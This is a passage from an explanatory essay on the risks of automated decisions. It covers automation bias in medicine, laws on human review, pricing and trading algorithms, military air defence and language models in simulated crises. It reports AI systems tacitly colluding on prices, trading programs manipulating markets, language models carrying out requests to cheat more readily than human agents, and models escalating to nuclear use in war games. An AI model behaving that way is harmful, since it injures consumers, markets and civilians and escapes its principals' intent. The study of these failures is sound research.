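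### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence suggests it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

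Radiologists failed to tell good advice from bad in both the mammogram experiment and the study by Agarwal and colleagues. They trusted the program too little in the latter, but this is compatible with their following bad advice in the mammogram experiment, since people can respond to advice differently in different settings. The mammogram figures probably overstate the problem in practice, because the error rate was far higher than most hospitals would tolerate and the radiologists had just seen a run of perfect suggestions.

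Large language models might make human review harder, because they can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer. But physicians don't always defer to them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4, which is now well out of date. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it seem to have missed good advice.

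Later studies suggest that how doctors use a model matters. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work that found larger benefits when physicians had training in AI or when the model was part of a collaborative process. In a trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets of notes, which is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot, but doesn't show whether they would have noticed if it had made a serious mistake.

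Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to catch errors, as Bainbridge warned about industrial operators in 1983. In a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, reported by HMP Global Learning Network, the share of unassisted examinations that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors began using AI to look for them. The study was observational, as the researchers stress in a release on Scimex, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another study that points to learning instead. It is not yet clear whether using AI generally makes doctors worse at working without it.

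### Who takes the blame

A human reviewer can also take the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the blame fell on operators who had only partial control of complex automated systems.

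The same could happen to a doctor who signs off an insurer's refusals or a manager who approves a program's dismissals. If a program produces 200 decisions a day and one employee must approve them all, the employee has less than two and a half minutes for each in an eight-hour day. If reading a file properly takes half an hour, the employee can properly read only 16 but is formally responsible for all 200.

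A risk score can also shield a judge from blame. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. A low risk score may have given some judges political cover to be more lenient. That could be good for defendants, but neither the judge nor the program's designers then fully answer for the decision.

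In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that most rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's errors, which they can't do reliably. He also argues that these policies can make a bad system seem acceptable. An agency that could not justify letting a flawed algorithm decide may gain permission to use it by adding a reviewer, who then takes responsibility for its mistakes. Green would require agencies to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and would open that evidence to public review.

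Defenders of human review reply that it fails because organisations do it badly. The Dutch officials did not know why they had been given a case, and an employee with two minutes per file has no time to investigate. On this view, reviewers need time, relevant information and the authority to disagree. The bird experiment and the value of clinical history to radiologists support this, since people contributed when they had information the program lacked.

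But the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment could disagree freely and often had the patient's history, and the program's predictions still did not help them on average. So good working conditions seem necessary but not sufficient, and Green's demand for evidence that the review works is reasonable. Good review also takes a lot of staff time. An organisation that automated to save staff time has a reason to cut the time its reviewers get, and any rivals have the same reason. Bank staff who approve transactions and programmers who check AI-written code can face the same pressure to spend less time on review.

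There are reasons besides accuracy to keep people involved. A Virginia judge who spares a young offender may be making a moral choice that the score does not cover. A person who hears an appeal can also accept an explanation that the form has no field for, such as why a document was late. Such a hearing has value even if the program makes fewer errors overall, but a person whose only task is to click "approve" does not provide that value.

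### Legal limits in Europe and California

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

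The word "solely" could let companies avoid the rule by having an employee approve every output. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily when deciding whether to lend.

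Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

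Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the result, and may not use the result if the person can't. For example, a program might flag an employee for frequent absence, and a manager who reads the file might find that the employee was on protected leave (National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*). The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on such a system.

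Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, calling it "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That bill would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). The new law leaves these out, so an employer may still let a program reject job applicants without meeting the law's requirements. Newsom also signed a law that bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement (PYMNTS, *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*).

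Senate Bill 947 does not define "primarily relies", so courts will probably have to. It also lets reviewers corroborate a result with the same data the system used. This could reveal a simple mistake, such as a wrong name or date. But if the data wrongly record protected leave as absence, a reviewer who checks only those data will reach the same wrong conclusion as the system. Reviewers may consult personnel files and interview witnesses, but the law does not require it.

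## Algorithms that learn to set prices and trade, 2016 to 2026

An expert could find the mistake in Robodebt because people had written the rule down. Some newer pricing and trading programs have no written rule and instead find a strategy by trial and error (reinforcement learning), working toward a goal their owners set, usually profit. Sellers had already begun to automate their prices by simpler means, and a study of over 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon found that more than a third of the vendors had done so by 2015.

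Economists worry that such programs could keep prices above the competitive level without being told to coordinate, which is called algorithmic collusion. In the two-firm game, rivalry pushed both firms into a choice that left them worse off. Price competition also hurts sellers, but it protects their customers. If pricing programs learn to stop undercutting one another, sellers gain at their customers' expense.

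### How Q-learning works

Most of the research uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table of scores with a row for each situation it can face and a column for each price it can charge. Each score estimates the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. The program usually picks the price with the highest score, but sometimes it picks one at random to find out what happens. It then adjusts the score for the price it chose:

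new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best score in the next situation)

Here *α* sets how much weight a new result gets, and *δ* sets how much future profit counts compared with present profit. Suppose *α* is 0.15 and *δ* is 0.95, and a price with a score of 100 earns a profit of 8 and leads to a situation where the best score is also 100. The new result gives a score of 8 + 0.95 × 100, or 103, so the program moves the old score 15% of the way there, to 100.45. It changes only one score at a time, which makes learning very slow.

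### Two simulated sellers

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market in which two Q-learning programs sold similar products. Each program could choose from 15 prices, and its situation was the pair of prices that both had charged in the previous period. Each therefore kept 3,375 scores, one for each price in each of the 225 possible situations. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and could not communicate. They chose prices at random at first and gradually experimented less.

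The researchers measured profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is what a perfect cartel would earn. Once the programs had settled, their profits reached 70% to 90%, depending on the programs' settings. The figure was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might not have learned that undercutting is profitable. Economists call it collusion when sellers keep prices high because each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week at high prices. One could cut its price and earn 14 for a week. But if this starts a price war in which it earns 6 in each of the next two weeks, it makes 26 over the three weeks instead of 30.

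Calvano and colleagues tested for retaliation by forcing one program to undercut the other for a single period. In a typical case, both had been charging 1.78 for a product that cost 1 to supply, when the competitive price was about 1.47. The other program responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to 1.54. Both then raised their prices gradually, usually returning to their original prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the undercutter's long-run profit in more than 95% of cases. Profits fell close to the competitive level when the researchers gave future profits little weight or removed the programs' memory of past prices, as one would expect if the threat of retaliation was keeping prices high.

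### Whether the programs really punish undercutting

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and got the same high prices and the same price war. But when the researchers forced one program to raise its price, which helps its rival, the rival usually cut its own price just as it did after an undercut. In 914 of the pairs, the programs returned to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every possible starting point. Most pairs would therefore return to their earlier prices after any forced price change, so the return to high prices after an undercut is weak evidence of a strategy against cheating.

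Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best possible response to each program's final strategy. A single undercut lost money in 92% of pairs, as in the original study. But a longer plan that anticipated the rival's reactions would have raised profits by 17.5% on average. In five pairs that trained until their strategies were stable, as in the original study, the gain was still 10.4%. They conclude that prices stay high because the programs stop experimenting before they find the better plan.

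Collusion is usually called "genuine" if retaliation sustains it and "spurious" if the programs merely fail to find a profitable price cut, as *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains. Calvano and colleagues report one result that points to retaliation. After a small undercut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again, which a mechanical return to higher prices doesn't easily explain. Retaliation therefore seems to discourage simple undercutting, but it wouldn't stop a rival that could plan ahead and knew how the program would react.

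Whether a threat of retaliation keeps prices high matters less to customers, who pay the high price either way. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes other researchers making this point and uses "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive level. The distinction matters more to a regulator, since removing a threat of retaliation won't lower prices that didn't depend on one.

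### Slow learning and artificial markets

A more practical objection is that Q-learning takes too long. With mid-range settings, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle. If a period lasts an hour, that is about 97 years. The programs began to raise their prices much earlier, but they had to try thousands of bad prices first. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) points out that a real firm would lose substantial profits while its program experimented.

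Newer methods learn faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used programs that treat prices as a continuous range, so a result at one price also changes the estimates for nearby prices. These programs could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years at one period an hour. But their profits were only about 30% of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel, and undercutting for one period was unprofitable in only 36% of the tests. That share had been 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, so an unprofitable undercut doesn't by itself show that a program has learned to collude. When undercutting was profitable, it usually raised profits by less than 1%.

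Firms could instead train their programs in a simulation before using them, but each program learns to coordinate with one particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, profits dropped from 85% to about 20% on their scale. The programs then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) found no recovery with further training, although collusion survived a change of partner when the researchers restricted the programs' strategies.

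The results also depend on simulation settings unrelated to the market. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso let the programs choose from 200 prices instead of 15, without training them for longer, most of the price increase disappeared. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. The simulations show that programs can arrive at high prices without being instructed to, but not how often this happens in real markets.

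### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority since 2013. Pricing software that learns from data became widely available to them in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied how margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, changed.

No public record shows which stations adopted the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in pricing. Two of them describe the method in a separate article, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They measured how often a station changed its prices each day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed abruptly within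 four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station with a good manager might both adopt early and earn more. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign that headquarters supported it. A decision at headquarters makes adoption more likely at each of the brand's stations but should have little to do with conditions at any one of them. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

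Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40%. This pattern suggests that the software raised margins by weakening competition. If it had done so by predicting demand better, stations with no competitor should have benefited too.

An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), suggests how margins rose. In markets where both stations had adopted the software, each became more likely to match a price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. A station that cuts its price gains customers only until its rival follows, so an immediate response removes most of the reason to cut. Where only one station has the software, the other can still react slowly, so undercutting it can still be profitable. Margins began to rise only about a year after both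 stations had adopted the software, which fits gradual learning better than an instruction to charge more.

One weakness of the study is that the researchers identified adopters partly by how quickly stations responded to rivals. Adopters would therefore be expected to match price cuts quickly, though this doesn't explain why they treat price increases differently. After the draft, the estimated share of adopters fell from 30% to 20% and the average effect on margins rose from 9% to 15%, so these estimates depend a lot on how the researchers infer which stations adopted. The effect in markets where every station adopted changed less, from 38% to almost 40%. Clark and Ershov also note that nobody can see whether competing stations bought the same software. If they did, the supplier's program might have coordinated their prices without either station's program learning to collude.

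This is also poor evidence that rivals forced stations to adopt pricing software. The data cover prices but not sales, so they can't show whether a station that kept setting prices by hand lost customers. Such a station may even have benefited from a rival's software, since a price war is more likely when two stations respond to each other by hand.

### Programs that learn to trade

Learning programs may coordinate sooner in financial markets, where frequent trading can let them interact millions of times in days or hours. *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein's 2026 paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, summarises two working papers he wrote with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. The three simulated a market with a market maker, traders who buy and sell at random, and long-term investors who don't react to news. Q-learning programs replaced the speculators, who learn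 about an asset's value before others do.

Speculators collude by trading less. Suppose a share trades at $100, but two speculators know it is worth $106, and the price rises by $1 for every 100 shares they buy. If each buys 200, the price rises to $104 and each gains $2 a share, or $400. If each buys only 150, the price rises to $103 and each gains $450. But if one buys 200 while the other buys 150, the first gains $500 and the second $375. Each is therefore tempted to buy more, so restraint is hard to maintain without an agreement.

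The programs maintained it anyway, in two ways. When there was little random trading, a program could tell from the price whether another had traded aggressively. The programs learned that a price beyond a certain threshold would lead the others to trade aggressively too, so they traded less aggressively.

With a lot of random trading, prices revealed too little for this to work, but a flaw in how the programs learned produced the same result. An aggressive trade could lose money by bad luck, which lowered that trade's score in the program's table. The program then avoided the trade, so it never corrected the score. The programs shared this bias, so they all traded too cautiously. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". At intermediate levels of random trading, neither mechanism worked, and the programs competed.

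Goldstein reports that both mechanisms reduce liquidity and make prices less accurate. In the example, the price moves $3 towards the share's true value instead of $4.

In the second working paper, the programs were given some ability to plan and learned to manipulate the market. When an asset's value rose, they bought enough to push its price too high, which attracted traders who follow trends, and then sold to those traders. This made prices less accurate and more volatile. Portfolio insurance and the sell program of 2010 also made price moves larger, but their owners lost money as a result, whereas these programs profited.

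Goldstein is too confident in arguing that such experiments apply well to real markets because a program can't detect whether it is in a laboratory. Trained pricing programs lost most of their coordination when they were given new partners, and a real market contains many kinds of trader. Researchers also don't know which firms use such learning programs, so nobody has yet been able to study trading the way Assad and colleagues studied petrol pricing.

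### Language models as sellers

A large language model already knows a great deal about business before it sets its first price, so it may need little or no experimentation. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. They told the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level within 300 periods, whereas Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed hundreds of thousands.

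Small differences in the instructions affected prices. Agents charged less when their instructions included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales volume, though they still charged more than the competitive price. The agents' written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war, which suggests why they tended not to undercut. A shop owner could easily write the version that leads to higher prices without knowing its effect.

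### Asking for profit instead of ordering a lie

In these experiments, people wanted profit and the programs found a way to get it that harms others. People may also delegate in this way because it lets them avoid asking for something dishonest. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this with a game in which participants earned more by reporting higher rolls of a die, so they could lie for money by, for example, rolling a two and reporting a six.

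About 95% of participants were honest when they reported their die rolls themselves. When they had to write explicit rules for a machine to follow, such as what to report after a two, about 75% were honest. When they only set the machine a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, 12% to 16% were honest. Asking for more profit let participants get a false report without explicitly ordering one, as they would by writing a rule to report a two as a six.

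The researchers also had people give written instructions to human agents and to language models. The models were much more likely than the human agents to carry out requests to cheat. An employee can refuse a dishonest order, and delegating to a machine can remove that safeguard. The stakes in the game were small, and the participants knew roughly what a goal of maximum profit would do, so the results may not carry over to a manager who buys complex pricing software. But in both lines of research, an owner can benefit from misconduct without having ordered it and, in the case of pricing, without knowing about it.

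### What competition law can reach

Competition law mostly targets agreements, so it applies when two sellers agree to fix prices and use software to do it. But sellers can usually keep prices high legally if they only watch and respond to each other, which lawyers call tacit collusion. Regulators have tolerated this partly because they think people find it hard to do without talking. Clark and Ershov note that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not violate the competition statutes of most jurisdictions, even if the software learns to collude.

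The cases so far concern competitors that use the same supplier, which can pass information between them. By 2023, tenants had brought more than 20 lawsuits in the United States against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Department of Justice sued the company in 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. The settlement would bar the software from using competitors' private data when recommending rents, and would let RealPage train it on such data only once the data was at least a year old. RealPage denied breaking the law.

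In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a similar suit against hotels in Las Vegas, holding that the hotels had not restrained trade merely by separately licensing the same pricing software. Some states have since tightened their laws. Since 1 January 2026, California has explicitly banned using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing other firms into adopting the prices it recommends. New York passed a law in 2025 banning landlords from using software that coordinates rents. None of these laws clearly covers two sellers whose separate programs learn to keep prices high.

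Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated market, which they can't do with a human manager. Clark and Ershov suggest running such tests before firms use the programs, and flagging any program that responds to price cuts in a way that keeps prices high. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had not trained together, the price increase shrank by 80%. A regulator that tests a program without its usual rival's program might therefore clear it, even if it charges high prices whenever the two compete.

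## Military decisions and the risk of unintended escalation, 1988 to 2026

Armed forces hide their systems from their opponents, so nobody can test opposing systems together before a war, as a regulator can with rival companies' pricing programs. Exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades, but no equivalent body can pause a battle or cancel its results. Competitive pressure is also harsher than in business, because a force that decides too slowly may lose ships or cities rather than customers.

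Air defence came under this pressure early, since an attacking aircraft or missile leaves only minutes or seconds to respond. Two sets of mistaken shootdowns show nearly opposite ways the response can go wrong.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard (Time's *Blaming men not machines*). The ship carried Aegis, a network of radars and computers that can track many targets at once. The captain, Will Rogers, gave the order to fire, and Aegis did not choose the target.

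The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) used the ship's recordings to reconstruct Rogers's decision to fire. He made it seven minutes and five seconds after the airliner was first detected. Rogers, who was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, learned of a possible threat about four minutes before the decision and had less than a minute to make the final choice. The airliner had taken off from an airport that Iran's air force also used, it was flying towards the ship, and it did not answer warnings.

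One operator identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter after his equipment picked up a military identification signal, which appeared only once. The signal may have come from another aircraft at the airport. The equipment did not follow the airliner automatically, so the operator had to keep manually adjusting the area it covered.

In the last half minute before the decision, Rogers also heard that the aircraft was descending towards him, although Aegis had correctly recorded it climbing. The officer who passed on the report could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but did not. A medical team advising the investigators suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress reject information that does not fit the attack they expect.

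Two senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the mistaken report of a descent mattered. General George Crist thought it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably was not decisive, because an aircraft at the true altitude could still have attacked. Both defended Rogers, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible. The armed forces were judging their own conduct, but the account of the error is more credible because the recordings contradicted the crew's testimony.

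The Vincennes is poor evidence that people trust machines too much, because its crew trusted one another and overlooked correct data from the ship's Aegis system. Letting Aegis decide might not have saved the airliner either, because it could not identify aircraft types. The large screens Rogers relied on could not show altitude, and Crowe recommended better displays.

### Patriot in 2003

The American Patriot air defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot over more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that the automatic mode's rules came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, where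 it was much easier to mistake one object for another.

The Army first advised against using the Patriot missile system's automatic mode. It came to rely on that mode after using Patriot against Iraqi missiles in 1991, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley warned of the risks in a 1992 paper, but the Army didn't act on the warning.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The electronic system that should have identified the jet as friendly also failed. According to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report by Paul Scharre for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), this battery needed an operator's approval to fire, and the operator accepted the classification.

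Commanders then put Patriot's launchers on standby so they could double-check before any shot. Later, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so one fired as soon as its launcher was ready. The interceptor found no missile and homed in on a US Navy F-18 instead. The two shootdowns killed three people.

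The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the Patriot missile system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. The board thought this suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while Patriot engaged enemy missiles only nine times.

When real targets are this rare, a large share of even a very accurate system's shots can be errors. If Patriot fired wrongly at one friendly flight in 20,000, it would hit about two aircraft in 41,000 flights. With nine correct engagements, two of its 11 shots would be wrong, or 18%, which matches the rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives for 2003.

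The board recommended more control by operators. But Patriot had also engaged all nine missiles, none of which did any damage, and Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This rule worked like the kill switches that market makers used in 2010, and had a similar drawback. Hawley says the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and the troops Patriot protected were lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

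Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the Army's laboratory also called for more expert crews. By 2017 the Army had taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley found that it had not lengthened their training much. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. American rules had required "positive human control" for about 20 years without defining it, and Hawley thought officials treated the requirement as met if someone was sitting at the console.

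### From flash crash to flash war

Neither case involved two opposing automated systems setting each other off, which the Flash Crash suggested could happen. An article in Defense One (2015) compared the crash with a 1983 false alarm caused by a malfunctioning Soviet early-warning system. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected an error and did not alert his superiors. The article called a person in this position a "human circuit breaker". In 2010, trading programs interacted too quickly for anyone to intervene in this way.

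Scharre developed the comparison into an argument about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. He writes in the CNAS report that a thousand identical machines may all make the same mistake at once, whereas people in the same situation tend to make different ones. He also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that when the parts of a complex system affect one another quickly, small faults can combine in ways nobody predicted and spread before anyone understands them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators took 2 hours and 20 minutes to find one valve that had stuck open. Such surprises are more likely in war because opponents look for weaknesses to exploit.

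In Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre added that markets have circuit breakers but "battlefields lack these fail-safes". He called the result a "flash war", in which machines interact and escalate a conflict before people can stop it.

Suppose two countries' armed drones patrol the same strait, and each side's drones return fire automatically. One drone mistakes a sharp turn for an attack and fires. If every shot draws two in reply and each round of replies takes five seconds, the tenth round comes 50 seconds after the first shot and contains 1,024 shots. If each shot instead has a 50% chance of drawing a single reply, the exchange averages two shots in all. Whether a mistake spreads depends on how readily the systems respond to one another as well as on their speed.

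Competitive pressure arises because each side may fear being slower than the other. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises his view that militaries do not necessarily want to remove people from decisions but may feel forced to. She quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how America would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions, but faster. A military could then face the same choice as the firms in the two-firm game, and the loser might not survive long enough to reverse its decision.

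### How far the comparison holds

Far fewer systems interact in air defence than on an exchange. The United States and its partners had about 60 Patriot batteries in Iraq, and the Defense Science Board found that a battery could be "very much alone", with poor links even to its own headquarters. This makes a chain reaction less likely than in a market where thousands of programs respond to the same prices, but a battery also can't easily catch its own mistakes by comparing its data with what others see. Large swarms of connected drones would be more like a market.

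The incentives differ too. Traders in a crash gain by selling first. Fear of a first strike can also push armed forces to act first, but political leaders usually have strong reasons not to start a war by accident. One side can also stop an exchange without the other's agreement. If one country's drones fire two shots for each one they receive, but the other's fire only one for every four, the shooting halves with every full cycle. The restrained side may lose more drones, so it must be able to withstand that loss.

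Feedback is much worse in war than in trading. A trading firm can learn from millions of trades, and other traders profit by correcting a wrong price, but nobody earns a similar profit by noticing that an apparent attack is not real. Patriot crews faced only nine real missiles in the 2003 Iraq war, and the Army had taken earlier success as proof that automatic mode was safe. Exercises help, but they can't include an enemy's secret programs.

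The clearest difference from trading is that military mistakes can be impossible to reverse. Exchanges cancelled the worst trades of 2010, but no one could undo the loss of Flight 655. A mistaken attack need not lead to war, because governments can still choose not to retaliate, but only if the later decisions remain slow enough for people to make them.

The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that military leaders should learn from the circuit breakers that markets adopted after 2010. An exchange can halt every trader, but an army can normally halt only its own systems. If the enemy keeps firing, a pause leaves the army undefended, as Patriot's withdrawal might have done. Rival governments could agree on shared pauses or keep a direct line open between commanders, but they would have to arrange this before a crisis and trust each other to comply.

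Some analysts think these fears ignore how armed forces work. *AI and Autonomy in War*, by CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy, points out that a weapon is one part of a larger process for using force. It judges that the commonly discussed dangers pose little real risk to civilians and friendly troops. Commanders dislike weapons they can't control, and the Air Force's restrictions on Patriot show that they will give up some defence to regain control. But the Air Force acted only after two shootdowns, and the Army had ignored a warning for 11 years.

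Automation can also give people more time. Crowe noted that Aegis's long-range radar lets a crew see aircraft earlier, although this helped little so close to an airport. Automatic defences could also let a commander wait longer before firing. Flight 655 was approaching at 5 to 6 miles a minute, and Rogers fired when it was about 9 miles away. If a reliable automatic defence against incoming missiles had let him wait until it was 4 miles away, he would have had nearly another minute to identify it. This benefit lasts only until the opponent fields faster weapons, but it is a reason to treat automatic sensing and last-moment defence differently from automatic attack.

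### Language models in simulated crises

Machines may also contribute to escalation by advising the people who decide. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional history of a flash war in which leaders in Washington and Beijing authorised a limited nuclear exchange, although neither side had fielded fully autonomous weapons.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries in simulated crises. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases an arms race led to the use of nuclear weapons. The models they tested are now well out of date.

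*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested more recent models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. They then simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the action could differ from the announcement. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew about the replacement.

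| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model took part 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so 7% means one case. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from the accident rule, though it had already chosen extreme actions on those turns. Gemini's one all-out war was deliberate. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when losing.

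GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against the other models, which learned that they could safely escalate against it. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight against the other models. The resemblance to competitive pressure is limited because the game's rules decided what counted as winning, and a real leader who gained territory through a nuclear war would hardly have won. Payne also notes that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so he can't fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

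A much larger study found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios. The researchers varied which country the model advised and some of the wording, and asked each model every version five times, for about 380,000 responses. In crises, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of responses, and almost all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of responses, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

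Payne's models faced an opponent over many turns, while Jensen and colleagues' models answered single multiple-choice questions, and only GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, so Jensen and colleagues' study was not a direct replication. The difference in results still suggests that the high rates of nuclear use in Payne's study depend heavily on his game. Those rates are weak evidence of how often a model would recommend nuclear use as an adviser.

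The models' inconsistency may be the more useful finding. All five answers agreed on just 43% of the crisis questions, even though only the order of the options changed. An official who consulted a model once could receive advice that the model would not repeat a minute later. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

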